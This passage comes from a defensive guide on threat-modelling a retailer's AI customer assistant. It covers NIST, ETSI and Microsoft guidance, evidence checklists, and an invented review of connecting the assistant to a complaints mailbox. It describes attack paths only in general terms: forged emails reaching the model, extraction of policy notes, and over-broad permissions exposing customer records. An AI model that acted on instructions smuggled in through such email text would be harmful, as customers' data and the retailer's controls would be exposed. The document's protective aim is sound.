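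The third source, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is still unfinished. A preliminary draft, published in December 2025, gives advice on applying NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). Commenters disagreed, for example, about whether to include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data, prompts and outside services in a product. NIST preferred to define a minimum set of entries that would add to existing software lists.

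NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". A full public draft and another workshop must come before the final version, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025). Nobody can comply with the profile yet, but a reviewer can borrow from the draft. Megas and colleagues recommend an inventory of models, keys, agents, integrations and permissions. Oddly, they give this advice under the use of AI for cyber defence, while in the column on securing AI systems they say standard practice is enough. The inventory is just as useful for the retailer's assistant.

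### What evidence would satisfy each item

A team can truthfully answer yes to every question in these documents without having checked anything. The reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that would look different if the answer were no.

| Check | Source | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory includes every connection | ETSI, Megas and colleagues | The reviewer picks several connections from the live settings and finds each one in the inventory |
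| Permissions match needs | ETSI | A function that needs each permission, and a failed attempt to exceed it with the assistant's own login |
| Changes lead to a review | ETSI | A dated review for each entry in the log of configuration changes, completed before the change went live |
| Unneeded functions are off | ETSI | A list of what the model and tools can do, and a test showing that the unused functions do not respond |
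| The team has considered real adversaries | Microsoft | Each attacker's goal, traced to an asset and a path on the map |
| Some actions can never happen | Microsoft | For each forbidden action, a control outside the model that blocks it |
| The team would notice tampering | Marshall and colleagues | A planted change, and a record of who found it and how soon |
| The team can revoke access quickly | Marshall and colleagues | A timed drill that also shows what else stopped working |
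| The team can recognise the assistant's traffic | Megas and colleagues | Logs that separate it from requests by staff and other programs |

The reviewer should choose the connections for the first check, because the team would pick ones it knew about. They should start from the live settings, because a comparison that starts from the inventory can't reveal a missing entry.

A connection missing from the inventory casts doubt on every later step, because the team cannot have ranked threats that pass through it, whereas a slow revocation drill is a problem with a single defence. A reviewer with only an hour should therefore check the inventory and permissions first.

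### Applying the checklist to the retailer's mailbox

Suppose an outside reviewer arrives a month after the retailer connects the assistant to the shared complaints mailbox. All the findings are invented.

| Check | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | The inventory records that the assistant reads the mailbox, but the live settings also let it send email | Fail |
| Permissions | It can read every message since the shop opened and write to any address | Fail |
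| Review of changes | The last review took place before the mailbox was connected | Fail |
| Unneeded functions | The application passes attached images to the model, although staff handle all photographs | Fail |
| Adversaries | The team lists people who write reviews or use the chat, but nobody who sends an email | Fail |
| Forbidden actions | Only the prompt tells the assistant not to send one customer's details to another | Fail |
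| Tampering | A supervisor spotted a planted change to a policy note the same day | Pass |
| Revocation | Staff cut off the mailbox in six minutes, and the chat kept working | Pass |
| Traffic | The logs show which requests came from the assistant | Pass |

The reviewer can find the most serious problem only by comparing the new connection with an older defence. The retailer had decided that the assistant should read and refund only the signed-in customer's orders. Someone who emails has not signed in, and a sender's address is easy to forge, so the order system has no proof of identity to check.

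A developer who needed the feature to work might let email requests use the assistant's old login, which would expose all 40,000 customers' records again. A reviewer who examined only the mailbox would miss this, because the mailbox would be working correctly.

The retailer could solve most of these problems by having a separate assistant, with its own account, handle email. This assistant would read only the text of the message it was answering and the policy notes. It could reply only to the sender and would have no access to orders or refunds. Customers who emailed about an order would receive a link to sign in to the chat.

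Counting paths as before, the original system had 4, and connecting the mailbox raised the total to 15. Using a separate email assistant would reduce the total to 5, because the only path added to the original 4 would let an emailer extract the policy notes. To confirm this, the reviewer should sign in as the email assistant and check that attempts to open an old message, read an order, issue a refund and write to a second address all fail.

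### When to redo the threat model

Adding the mailbox clearly called for a new review, but other changes are easier to overlook. A small team can't repeat the whole exercise after every change, but it can redo the affected part.

| What happened | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Somebody added a data source, tool or permission | The map, the count of paths, and any defence that relied on the old arrangement |
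| The supplier changed the model | The red-team tests, since the new model may follow instructions that the old one refused |
| Attackers hit a similar product | That attack, traced step by step on the map |
| An attack became cheaper | The forecast of attempts and the ranking |
| A test or incident revealed an unlisted threat | The search for threats near it on the map |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | The comparison between the inventory and the live settings |

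Model changes need particular attention because the supplier may make them without any action by the retailer. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. It also suggests that they offer fixed versions so that customers can test a new model before switching to it. The retailer should use fixed versions if the supplier offers them.

The last row is for changes that nobody reported. Neither ETSI nor Microsoft sets an interval for routine reviews. For a system as small as the retailer's, comparing the inventory with the live settings might take an hour, so doing it monthly would be reasonable. If the comparison keeps finding unreported changes, the retailer's process for approving changes isn't working.

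### Measuring whether threat modelling works

This work takes time, so the retailer's managers may reasonably want proof that it prevents incidents. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists benefits such as earlier detection of misuse and a lower chance of catastrophic failure, but gives no measurements of them.

A single company would struggle to prove that threat modelling reduces incidents. Suppose 5% of AI products have a serious incident each year, and threat modelling halves the rate to 2.5%. A study would need about 900 products with threat models and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Teams that do threat modelling are probably also more careful in other ways, and the study would have to account for that.

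It is much easier to test whether independent teams find the same threats. The retailer could give its map to two groups that don't talk to each other and have someone else match their lists. Suppose one group finds 20 threats, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists, which makes 35 different threats. The method that the retailer used to estimate its unlisted AI tools gives an estimated total of 20 × 25 / 10 = 50, so about 15 threats are probably on neither list.

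As with the tools, this is probably an underestimate. The result also depends on how the two lists are matched, since one group might write "prompt injection" where the other lists four separate attacks that use it. But an overlap this small would still be a clear reason not to rely on one group's list.

The retailer can also track how many problems its threat model anticipated. Each time a test, bug report or incident reveals a problem, somebody records whether the threat model already included it. If it included 9 of the year's 12 problems, the team anticipated 75% of them. This score leaves out threats that never came to light, and a team could inflate it by listing everything imaginable. Examining the three problems the team missed is more useful. If all three involved text that reached the model by email, the team knows to revise the part of the threat model that covers email.

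Microsoft also suggests measuring whether the company's own monitoring detects misuse or whether the company learns of it mainly from users' reports. The retailer could record this for each case with almost no effort. If customers usually noticed misuse first, the retailer would have to assume it was missing attacks that don't bother customers, such as someone quietly copying order records.
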